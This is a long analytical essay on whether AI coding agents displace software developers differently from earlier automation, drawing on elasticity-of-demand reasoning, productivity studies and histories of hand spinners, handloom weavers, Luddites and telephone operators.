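# Does AI's Displacement of Software Developers Differ in Kind from Earlier Automation?

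## What is the dispute, and what would count as a difference in kind?

Much of the software that developers have written over the past half-century automates work that people used to do. For example, travellers now book flights on websites, and far fewer of them call a travel agent. AI tools can now write software too, and developers disagree, often bitterly, about what this means for their trade and what anyone owes them as a result.

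Some call the change wrong and want to resist it. In *Programming Isn’t Special*, Glyph points to the writers who went on strike over AI and the thousands of artists who signed open letters against it, and asks why programmers, who also do creative work, keep using the tools. Newport argues in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* that only technology companies would clearly gain from deskilling, which lets workers with less training produce what used to require long training. In *Be a Luddite*, the developer pragdave takes as a model the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. In pragdave's reading, the Luddites objected to how owners introduced the machines, and wanted training and apprenticeships.

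Others ask for protection. In July 2026 union leaders gave Google's chief executive a petition from 4,500 employees who wanted guaranteed severance pay and an end to performance quotas, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Silicon Valley's office workers have mostly avoided unions, but KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) names AI as one of their new reasons to join.

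Other developers reply that the trade has no special complaint. "We're a field premised on automating other people's jobs away," wrote Thomas Ptacek in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025), and the undated essay *The loom-maker's luddism* accuses developers of discovering the evils of automation only when it reached them. Ptacek's essay drew 695 comments in two hours on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with developers (Willison, 2025).

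Developers disagree among themselves about the dispute, which is unusual among people whose work AI can imitate. Dash (2026), in *What do coders do after AI?*, gives three reasons why developers resent the tools less than artists do. They have shared code freely for more than fifty years, their tools have always written part of their code for them, and hardly any of them have experience organising as workers. This is one insider's impression, but it helps explain why the loudest critics of the developers' complaint are often developers.

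### Three claims that need separate answers

The dispute usually mixes three claims, about novelty, consistency and treatment. The novelty claim, which is factual, is that AI's effect on developers differs in kind from what happened to weavers or telephone operators. The consistency claim is that developers who complain have automated other people's work, so they are in no position to object when someone automates theirs. The treatment claim is that governments or employers should treat developers differently from other workers who lose their jobs to machines.

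Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, suppose twenty developers maintain the software that controls a railway's signals, and their employer buys AI tools and dismisses fifteen of the developers.

Suppose AI displaces most software developers within two years, and no machine has ever taken over most of a skilled trade that fast. The event would be new. But if these developers wrote software only for calculations that no person ever did by hand, they put nobody out of work, so they can consistently object to losing their own jobs. And if a bakery in the same town closes that week, its fifteen bakers need the same income and retraining, so the novelty of the developers' displacement doesn't entitle them to extra help.

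Suppose that AI's takeover of software development is as ordinary as the spreadsheet's takeover of ledger work, and that the developers had spent the previous ten years replacing signal clerks with software. They argued against severance pay for the clerks but now demand it for themselves. Their complaint is inconsistent, even though nothing about the takeover is new and the fair policy is to pay both groups.

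Finally, suppose the event is still ordinary and the developers have a clean record. The five who remain could not keep the signals safe if the AI tools failed, so the government pays the other fifteen a retainer for three years, but it offers the bakers no retainer. This different treatment is right because it protects passengers, not because of novelty or anyone's past conduct.

People who infer one claim from another are therefore skipping a step. The argument "This has never happened before, so we need special protection" holds only if the usual help fails against the new harm. The argument "You did it to the clerks, so you deserve no help" would deny help to all developers, including recent graduates who have automated nothing, because of what some developers did. Different treatment could also mean worse treatment, since someone might think that well-paid people need less help.

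### Tasks, occupations and the people in them

A task is one piece of the work in an occupation, such as testing a program or connecting a telephone call. A job usually combines several tasks (*The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, 2026), and an occupation includes jobs with different mixes of tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the occupation may shrink, grow or only change in content.

Confusing tasks with occupations can change an estimate several times over. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes the best-known case. The economists Frey and Osborne had experts score how readily computers could do each of 702 American occupations as a whole, and concluded that 47 percent were at high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn then looked at the tasks within those occupations. People with the same job title do different tasks, and many in the "high-risk" occupations did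 things computers could not. The estimate fell to between 9 and 14 percent across the rich countries they studied. Similarly, a report that AI writes most of a company's code covers only one task, so it doesn't show how many developers the company needs.

The present dispute centres on the coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with limited human direction. A developer types a goal in ordinary language, and the agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs tests and tries again when one fails. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its own agent, divides this loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can manage, found that one Anthropic model could handle software tasks of at least 16 hours,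 close to the limit of what METR's test could measure.

Developers who use agents are left mostly with choosing what to do and checking the agent's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do, and the agent made about 80 percent of the decisions on how to do it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved some type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The sample was not representative, but the result suggests that developers are already giving up part of the checking too.

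Displacement is the loss of work to automation, including work that a person never got. Incumbents are the people already in an occupation when automation arrives, and entrants are the people who would have joined it. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes how an employer can reach the same smaller payroll by different routes. A hiring freeze shuts out entrants and spares incumbents. Leaving posts empty when people quit shrinks a group gradually. Dismissal puts the loss on incumbents, who have already built a working life around the job.

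These routes call for different remedies. Guaranteed severance, which the Google petitioners want, helps workers who are dismissed but not graduates who are never hired. Those graduates lose both a wage and the training that leads to better jobs. They are also hard to count because, as Meng and Chen caution, public data on young workers' employment cannot separate those who were never hired from those who were hired and then lost their jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that economists still disagree over whether AI has cut junior hiring more than senior hiring.

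### Tests for a difference in kind

Every machine is new in some respect, so a new feature alone is little evidence of a difference in kind. A difference in kind requires a feature that earlier automation lacked and that also changes who loses, how much they lose or what others owe them. Without such a feature, the history of earlier trades remains a fair guide to what developers can expect. Six questions help to identify such a feature.

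Automation has shut newcomers out of occupations before. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the US telephone network, one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the change hurt existing operators and closed the occupation to most of the young women who would have followed them. A stronger candidate for a difference in kind would be a trade that keeps and still needs its experienced workers but loses the entry-level jobs that train their successors. The resulting shortage of experts would appear years later.

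One question is how fast jobs disappear. The use of agents has spread quickly. Wu and colleagues cite one survey in which 31 percent of developers used them in 2025 and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 that put the figure at 59 percent. But employment can change slowly even when a tool spreads fast, and the speed of the change in employment is what matters to the people affected.

Automation varies in breadth, affecting one trade or many at once. Telephone operators made up about 1.9 percent of employed American women in 1920. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that economists at the International Monetary Fund estimate AI may affect as many as 40 percent of all jobs, though not every affected job is necessarily lost. Breadth would become a difference in kind if AI reached the trades that displaced developers would otherwise move into. The economist Anton Korinek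 expects something like this from artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any cognitive task, because it might leave few kinds of work that only people can do. Whether today's coding agents are an early stage of that is a separate question, and losing a development job to one of them does not yet show that every other office job is disappearing too.

The dispute is also about skill. The machines that the Luddites attacked let people with little training make goods that had taken years to learn to make. The developer joaoabbottgribben, in *Looms & Agents*, thinks the comparison fails here because software needs constant repair by someone who understands what the code is for. Anthropic's data partly support this. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached a verified success 34 percent of the time and people in other occupations 29 percent, so a background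 in coding gave only a small advantage. Knowledge of the problem mattered more. Users whom Anthropic's classifier rated as novices at the task succeeded in 15 percent of sessions, against 28 to 33 percent for everyone rated intermediate or above. Anthropic sells the agent, its own models judged the results, and the people in other occupations had chosen to try it, so the gap between occupations may well be wider in general. Still, weavers would recognise this sort of deskilling. It would be new if a machine also took over the judgement and left nobody with a skill worth paying for.

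The source of the machine's ability is a different sort of test, because it bears more on fairness than on employment. Language models learned to program from code that people had written, much of which developers had published for one another to use. Earlier machines also embodied the knowledge of the craftsmen they replaced, and *The loom-maker's luddism* describes the textile mills this way. Anything new would have to lie in the scale or directness of the copying, or in the lack of consent. Such a difference might strengthen developers' claim to a share of the proceeds, but it would not change their chances of finding work.

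The last question is what displaced workers can do next. When machines took over spinning in the late eighteenth century, many home spinners moved into weaving, which was growing because yarn had become cheap. When power looms arrived a generation later, the home weavers had nowhere comparable to go, so a lack of alternatives for incumbents is not new. The outcome for later generations is a more useful standard. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who might have become telephone operators found work as typists, secretaries and restaurant staff, and their overall employment did not fall. Economists call the creation of new tasks that need people "reinstatement", and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat it as the force that offsets displacement. If reinstatement failed for entrants as well as incumbents, and kept failing after the economy had had time to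 adjust, developers would face something that the telephone operators' successors did not.

### When a difference of degree is enough

Developers could be worse off than workers in earlier trades even if their situation meets none of these tests. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that the workers with the least time to adjust, and the most invested in the occupation, suffer most. The time workers have to adjust differs in degree, not kind, but a simple calculation shows how much it can matter.

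If 5 percent of the workers in a trade of 100 leave each year to retire or change careers, and nobody joins, about 60 remain after ten years (100 × 0.95^10). Automation could therefore remove 40 of the 100 jobs over a decade without any current worker losing their job. It would instead affect newcomers. At its old size the trade would have hired five people a year, so about 50 people would have to look for work elsewhere.

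If the same 40 jobs disappear in two years, ordinary departures shrink the trade from 100 workers to only about 90, and employers must dismiss 30 people to reach 60. The machine and the number of jobs it removes are the same as in the slow decline, but now three in ten incumbents lose their work, where none did before. A law on severance pay, which would have helped no one in the slow decline, becomes what the dismissed workers need most.

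## When does automation reduce the number of jobs in a trade?

A machine that takes over 40 percent of a trade's work may remove far fewer than 40 percent of its jobs, or none, although the earlier calculation for a shrinking trade assumed the loss of 40 jobs. The product gets cheaper, so people may buy more of it, and the trade may need people to run and check the machine. Most of the disagreement about developers' jobs comes from different guesses about the size of these effects.

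### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Displacement shifts tasks from people to machines, and reinstatement adds new tasks for people. Automation also has a productivity effect. It makes production cheaper, so customers buy more of the product or spend their savings on something else, which raises the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do.

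If a company has 100 developers who split their time equally among ten tasks, and AI takes over four of those tasks, the company needs only 60 developers to produce the same software. If the software then gets cheaper and sales rise 30 percent, the company needs 78. If supervising the AI is a new task that takes 15 people, the total is 93. If sales had risen by two-thirds instead, the company would have needed all 100 developers even without the new task.

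The productivity effect is weakest when a machine is barely cheaper than the people it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. These machines displace as many people as much better ones would, but they save too little money to create much demand elsewhere. A mediocre coding agent could therefore be worse for developers than an excellent one.

Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, isn't automatic either. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 partly to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and partly to weaker reinstatement. Some of the gains also occur in other industries, where they do little for the people whose tasks were automated, so a rule for a single trade has to be narrower.

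### The elasticity rule

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Let output per worker rise by a small share g. Each unit of the product now takes about g less labour. If labour is a share s of the total cost, the cost of a unit falls by sg, and if the price falls with the cost, purchases rise by εsg. The trade has to produce εsg more, but each worker already produces g more, so employment changes by about

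(εs − 1)g.

Automation reduces the number of jobs in a trade when the price elasticity of demand for its product, ε, is less than 1/s, where s is labour's share of the product's cost. Jobs grow if ε is greater than 1/s. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) derives the special case in which labour is the whole cost, so the threshold is an elasticity of one.

The table applies the same reasoning to developers whose output rises by 50 percent. A change this large needs exact figures because the rule is accurate only for small changes.

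| Developers' share of cost | Price elasticity | Change in price | Change in purchases | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | −33% | +125% | +50% |
| 100% | 0.5 | −33% | +22% | −18% |
| 60% | 2 | −20% | +56% | +4% |
| 60% | 1.5 | −20% | +40% | −7% |

In the top row, the price falls to 1/1.5 of its old level, and purchases rise to 1.5², or 2.25, times theirs. Each developer produces 1.5 times as much, so meeting that demand takes 1.5 times as many developers. When developers are only 60 percent of the cost, the price falls by only a fifth, because the other 40 percent (office space, computers, salespeople) doesn't get cheaper. An elasticity of 2 is then barely enough to keep the number of jobs from falling.

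After the first improvement, developers account for 40 of every 80 dollars of cost, so their share has dropped from 60 percent to 50. If a second improvement raises output per developer by another 50 percent and the elasticity is still 2, employment falls by 4 percent, back to exactly where it began. A third improvement would push it below the starting point. Customers still respond as strongly to lower prices, but each improvement lowers the price by a smaller percentage because labour makes up less of the cost.

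The rule leaves out the price of the AI. Suppose the software used to cost 100 dollars to make, and the first improvement cuts this to 80 dollars but adds 8 dollars in agent fees, for a total of 88. At an elasticity of 2, the 4 percent gain in jobs becomes a 14 percent loss. The rule also holds only if companies pass their savings on to customers. A company with few competitors could keep its price the same, sell no more than before and need a third fewer developers.

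It also assumes that developers write all the software. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, expects more software and fewer developers, because restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never hired a developer will now build their own programs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, doubt this. They point out that people hoped for the same thing from earlier programming languages, and that a lack of judgement, rather than syntax, held amateurs back. Anthropic's finding that people in other occupations succeed almost as often as software workers gives Schmidt some support, but a successful session is much easier to achieve than a program that still works three years later.

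### Why cloth, steel and cars gained jobs and then lost them

If the elasticity of demand decides whether automation reduces jobs, it matters that this elasticity can change. American cotton mills, steelworks and car plants hired more people for decades while machines cut the labour needed for each unit of output, and then employment fell. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Between 1958 and 2011, however, the number of production workers in American mills making broadwoven cloth fell from over 300,000 to 16,000.

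Bessen's explanation is that people put cloth to many uses and value some much more than others. A first set of clothes, for example, is worth more to them than curtains. Suppose cloth has a hundred possible uses, each needing the same amount of cloth and worth from 1 to 100 dollars. At a price of 80 dollars, people buy cloth for only the 20 most valuable uses, and a 10 percent price cut adds eight more, which raises purchases by 40 percent. At 20 dollars, they already buy for 80 uses, and the same 10 percent cut adds only two, which raises purchases by 2.5 percent. The elasticity of demand falls from 4 to 0.25 although tastes stay the same. Bessen shows that several other common distributions of value also give an elasticity above one at high prices and below one at low prices.

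Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, follow this pattern. The elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Imports also reduced employment in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, but most of the decline in jobs came earlier.

Whether automation reduces jobs in a trade depends more on the trade's position on this curve than on the speed of its machines. While the elasticity of demand is high, faster automation leads to faster hiring, but once customers have nearly all they want, it removes jobs.

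Software still seems to be on the rising part of the curve. Bessen (2026) reports in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that real output per American developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Real software output has grown by about 9.3 percent a year, so companies have needed more developers despite the productivity gains. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with farming, which lost most of its jobs because people can eat only so much.

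These figures show that demand has grown faster than productivity, but not that lower prices caused the growth. People also buy more software when they get richer or when new products such as the smartphone appear. If much of the growth came from these causes, the price elasticity is lower than it looks, and a sudden AI-driven fall in costs would create fewer jobs than the past two decades suggest. Fortune (2026) raises the same doubt about the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines increased the total use of coal. The paradox holds only if lower prices bring out unmet demand.

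### What AI speeds up, and what it doesn't

The size of g is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software development into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for failures. In their view, AI has sped up the writing and left the other two largely unchanged. Deciding what to build takes knowledge of users, markets and regulations, and delivery needs someone who understands the system well enough to be accountable for it.

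In surveys, the share of working time developers spend writing code ranges from 9 to 61 percent. If writing code took no time and nothing else changed, a developer at the low end could produce about 10 percent more, and one at the high end about two and a half times as much. A company's claim that AI writes all its code is consistent with either increase.

Their main evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, and used Microsoft's records to see when some of them adopted its AI tools. It matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

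Interactive agents, which work alongside a developer, raised lines of code by 741 percent, to about eight times the earlier level. Pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for review, rose by 65 percent. Releases, the packaged versions of a program, rose by only 20 percent. With all the tools together, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, lines of code rose to 17 times the earlier level and releases rose by 30 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the eightfold rise in code from interactive agents with the 30 percent rise in releases from all the tools. The gap is wider when both figures cover the same tools.

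Lines of code exaggerate the gap, because agents write wordier code than people do. The measure of releases covers only public projects by developers who had published releases before, so it misses the internal software that most companies run on. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) partly addresses this omission with records of 300 million work events at 718 companies. Chen and Stratton also found that gains in coding did not fully carry through to output or employment. After companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

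Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. Satisfied demand would produce this pattern, but so would extra apps that are poor or hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that apps compete for a fixed amount of attention, whereas companies still have plenty of work that software could take over.

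Experiments give a less stable picture. In a METR trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. People still quote this result, but the tools it tested are now outdated. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that developers from the first trial were now 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits were 4 percent faster, though neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks both are probably underestimates, because many developers refused to join if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

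Technical workers whom METR (2026) surveyed estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects these estimates are too high, since people in its first trial thought they were faster when they were slower. The newest experiment avoids both refusals and self-estimates by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, people tried to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The newer model therefore made people about 1.8 times as fast on this task, but the comparison doesn't show the gain over working without AI.

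Speeding up one task raises total output by a smaller factor, because the task is only part of the job. In July, METR (2026) calculated how an eightfold rise in code per contributor at Anthropic would affect total research output. In the simplest version of the calculation, output is multiplied by 8 to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a quarter, eight times the code gives about 1.7 times the output.

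Bottlenecks limit how many developers a company can do without, but they also limit how cheap software can get. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to increase the demand for developers, but they also claim that AI leaves most of the work untouched, which would limit this effect. Bottlenecks make the change in employment smaller, but whether employment rises or falls still depends on how strongly demand responds to price. For example, if output per developer rises by 30 percent and developers are 60 percent of the cost, employment rises by about 4 percent when the elasticity of demand is 2 and falls by about 11 percent when it is 1.

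### Agents that plan and check their own work

The bottleneck argument depends on which parts of the work AI helps with, and agents now help with more of them than autocomplete did. Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to the autocomplete results in which code and the human effort of assembling and reviewing it can hardly substitute for each other. In this model, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if AI did nothing after the code was written. Interactive agents raised releases by more than that because they also helped to organise and document changes. Unattended agents submit pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving further up the production chain and that the gap between code and finished software may narrow.

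Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI won't change much, because a lack of capability isn't what holds back deciding and delivering. Demirer disagrees in part. He told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people do only because AI does them badly. Those bottlenecks last only until a model can do the tasks well. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) reports evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks, and work of that length includes a lot of planning.

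Automation of checking appears to be further behind. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, those in which people reviewed code written by people led to related code changes more often than those involving AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of developers who volunteered their records, in which only 44 percent of the agents' code survived into the developers' saved changes. So people still have to check the code, although many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed already approve some of an agent's actions without looking closely.

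Better evidence exists but remains private. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's entire research process, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even if accountability always requires a person, it doesn't require any particular number of people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future developer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. The comparison is less comforting than they intend, because one crane operator does the work of many labourers. If a law required a person to answer for a railway's signals, the railway could comply with five developers where it used to employ twenty.

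Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about the part of the work that involves making decisions. Once a company can delegate a decision to AI, so can its competitors, and the advantage moves to some harder decision that AI can't yet make. This could keep human judgement valuable for a long time. Developers' jobs would depend on whether they make those harder decisions, and a company might prefer to give them to someone who knows the customers.

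The elasticity rule applies only to trades in which machines make workers more productive. Bessen notes that if machines replace the workers completely, demand no longer affects employment, because extra sales create no work for people. He found only one occupation in the 1950 American census, elevator operator, that automation had largely eliminated by 2010. While developers still do part of the work, growing demand can create jobs for them, but demand has to respond more strongly to price as their share of the cost shrinks. If developers account for 60 percent of the cost, the elasticity must be above about 1.7 for a small improvement to add jobs. At 20 percent, it must be above 5, a level that only the car industry reached in Bessen's estimates, in 1910.

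## What happened to earlier trades and to the people in them?

The elasticity rule predicts how many jobs a trade will have, but not who will hold them, what they will pay or what happens to everyone else. History is the best evidence on those questions. Machines took over tasks that British textile workers, American telephone operators and American bank tellers did for a living. Some lost their work almost overnight and others over half a century, and the loss fell mostly on newcomers in some cases and on veterans in others.

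### The end of hand spinning

Until about 1770, women in most parts of Britain spun wool, flax or cotton into yarn at home, often in the months when farms had no work for them. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that 8 percent of the population, about 700,000 people, did this work, which probably made it the country's largest employment outside agriculture. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). A new machine called the mule had cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780, and power-assisted mules had cut it to 300 by about 1795.

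Nobody collected unemployment figures at the time, so Schneider worked through more than 200 written sources. The most useful are surveys by travelling writers around 1770 and in 1797, and the replies that parishes sent to a commission on poor relief in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Some places appear in both the earliest and the latest survey. Around 1770 women could find work in all of these places, and more than 40 percent of the places had spinning. By 1834 none of their replies mentioned spinning, and half of the places had only little or irregular work for women.

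Parishes writing to a commission on poor relief had some reason to emphasize hardship, and the countryside had changed in other ways over those sixty years, but a number of them named the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The new factories did not make up for that loss. In the 1851 census they employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

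Weaving took in many of the displaced spinners in the cotton districts. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) puts the number of cotton handloom weavers at 37,000 in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Even if every additional weaver had been a former spinner, weaving would have absorbed only about 200,000 of the 700,000 displaced spinners.

Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the damage from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s. A woman who lost her spinning income in 1785 could have had a granddaughter who looked for work in the same village in 1834 and found none. Schneider suggests that the loss helped to push women out of paid work altogether, and notes that their paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. If new work failed to appear even for later generations, developers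 would differ from telephone operators, but the same thing has already happened to women spinners, whose work economic historians mostly did not count.

### The rise and collapse of handloom weaving

Cheap yarn made weavers scarce, and for a generation they prospered. Allen calculates that between 1793 and 1817 they earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had kept its 1770s ratio to a building labourer's. The trade was easy to learn and a weaver needed little equipment, so thousands joined. In 1806 a handloom weaver in cotton earned 240 old pence (£1) a week, about twice as much as a cotton factory worker. By 1820 weavers earned 99 pence, a fifth less than factory workers, and by 1830 they earned 75.

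Allen's estimates of the number of weavers and machines follow a different timetable.

| Year | Cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | none | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | about 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | about 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | all | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Weavers' pay fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830, and 141 pence of that fall had come by 1820, when power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. The power loom can therefore hardly explain all of the collapse of 1800 to 1820, although the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* attributes it to the loom. Another 56,000 people became weavers while pay was falling, and the trade had no way to keep them out. The end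 of the wars with France in 1815 also closed the period that Allen and others call the weavers' golden age. It seems more likely that overcrowding brought pay down and that the power loom then prevented any recovery.

The weavers' losses showed up in their pay and hours, not in the number of jobs, which was higher in 1820 than ever before. By one account, weavers worked four days a week in the good years; by the 1830s they were said to work 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers were petitioning Parliament and may have exaggerated, but Acemoglu and Johnson find the same decline in the reports of people with no sympathy for them. The worst years came in slumps. The Open University's *‘Alas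 Poor Weavers’* estimates that between half and three-quarters of handloom weavers had too little work, or none, in the depression of 1825–27.

Some handloom weavers stayed in the trade because they disliked factory discipline and preferred to keep their independence at lower pay, but most had few other choices. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, spinning was already mechanized, and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to take in so many people. Power-loom owners also preferred to hire women, whom they could pay less.

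When the number of weavers did fall, it fell too fast for retirement alone to explain. If 5 percent of the 188,000 weavers of 1835 had left each year, as in the earlier example of a shrinking trade, and nobody had joined, about 113,000 would have remained in 1845, but there were only 60,000. An ageing trade loses people faster than 5 percent a year, but even so, tens of thousands very likely gave up weaving in the middle of their working lives.

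Their children did not do much better at first. Real wages across the British economy were roughly flat until at least the 1820s, and Acemoglu and Johnson date the spread of new kinds of work to the railway age and, on a large scale, to the years after 1850. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour, but he retracted that view in a chapter he added to his main work in 1821.

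Allen also argues that the weavers' high earnings helped to create the machine that ruined them, which matters for any well-paid trade. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, sent its shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. Factories could still make money with it because they ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, paid the women who worked it less than hand weavers earned, and used another new machine to prepare the thread, so that one weaver with an assistant could run two looms. Allen calculates that if hand weavers had earned no more, relative to labourers, than they did in the 1770s, a power loom would have had to run at about 70 times a minute to break even, a speed engineers reached only around 1820.

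Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but manufacturers in Ulster, where weavers earned very little, still used hand weavers in the 1840s, when machines already made nearly all of Britain's cotton cloth. They switched to power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had pushed wages up. Horrocks's loom was a "so-so" technology, worth using only because the weavers it replaced were expensive. A mediocre coding agent can be worth using for the same reason, since developers are among the best-paid workers in any large occupation.

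### Who the Luddites were

The Luddites, the most famous opponents of textile machinery, were at first framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, not spinners or handloom weavers. The machine they attacked was not new. They made stockings on hand-operated frames, which they usually rented from their employers and kept at home. According to the University of Nottingham, they objected to unfair pay, to the rent on the frames, and to employers who paid them in goods instead of money. They also objected to "cut-ups", stockings cut from wide sheets of knitted material and sewn together. Employers had begun using untrained workers to make these and were selling them as proper stockings, which came off the frame in one piece.

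Early in 1811 knitters crept into workshops and removed a small part, the jack wire, from wide frames, which stopped the machines without wrecking them. On 11 March, after a peaceful gathering in Nottingham, a crowd in the village of Arnold began smashing the frames. According to the Victorian Web, attackers had damaged about a thousand machines, worth between £6,000 and £10,000, by the following February. They signed their threats as Ned Ludd, a leader who, according to The National Archives, never existed. In January 1812 the knitters issued a declaration, which the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces as *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*. They claimed that a royal charter from Charles II gave them the power to break frames that made fraudulent goods.

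Pragdave's view that the Luddites objected to how owners used machines therefore fits the Nottinghamshire knitters well. It fits less well in the north of England, where the movement soon spread, because skilled workers there faced machines that could replace them outright. The knitters' case also shows that deskilling doesn't need an invention. Their employers used an old machine, lowered the standard of the product and hired workers who had never served an apprenticeship.

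### Telephone operators

Textile records seldom track workers from one job to the next, so it is hard to tell what happened to incumbents from what happened to entrants. American telephone exchanges are a better case. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard, until dial telephones let equipment at the exchange make the connection. Each city switched over in a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation, and the local newspaper almost always reported it. The timing was partly a matter of chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

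Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 pages of newspapers to date these changes. They focused on about 2,800 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had switched to dial by 1940. Using the censuses from 1910 to 1940, they compared young women's work before and after the switch with the trend in cities that still had operators. The study is about young, white, American-born women because they were nearly the only people AT&T hired as operators. The company employed no Black operators until after 1940.

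The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city changed over to mechanical switching. These jobs made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment at any one time. But up to 40 percent of operators left every year and were replaced, so as many as 15 percent of women born around 1900 may have held the job at some point. When entry-level work disappears from a trade with high turnover, many more people lose the chance of a first job than the trade employed at any one time.

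Young women's overall employment nevertheless held up, because other occupations grew. Among employed young women, the share working as telephone operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8 points. Women in their early twenties tended to find office jobs that paid about as well. Teenagers more often ended up waiting tables, and the typical pay of the occupations they entered fell by about 2 percent.

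Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change had almost no effect on the share of all young women in work, but the margin of error is about 0.8 of a percentage point in either direction, and the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.7 of a point. At the usual standard of confidence, the employment figures alone are too imprecise to rule out that most would-be operators found no work. The matching growth in other occupations makes that unlikely. The effect on wages is harder to judge, because a rise or fall of 10 percent could go undetected in the data.

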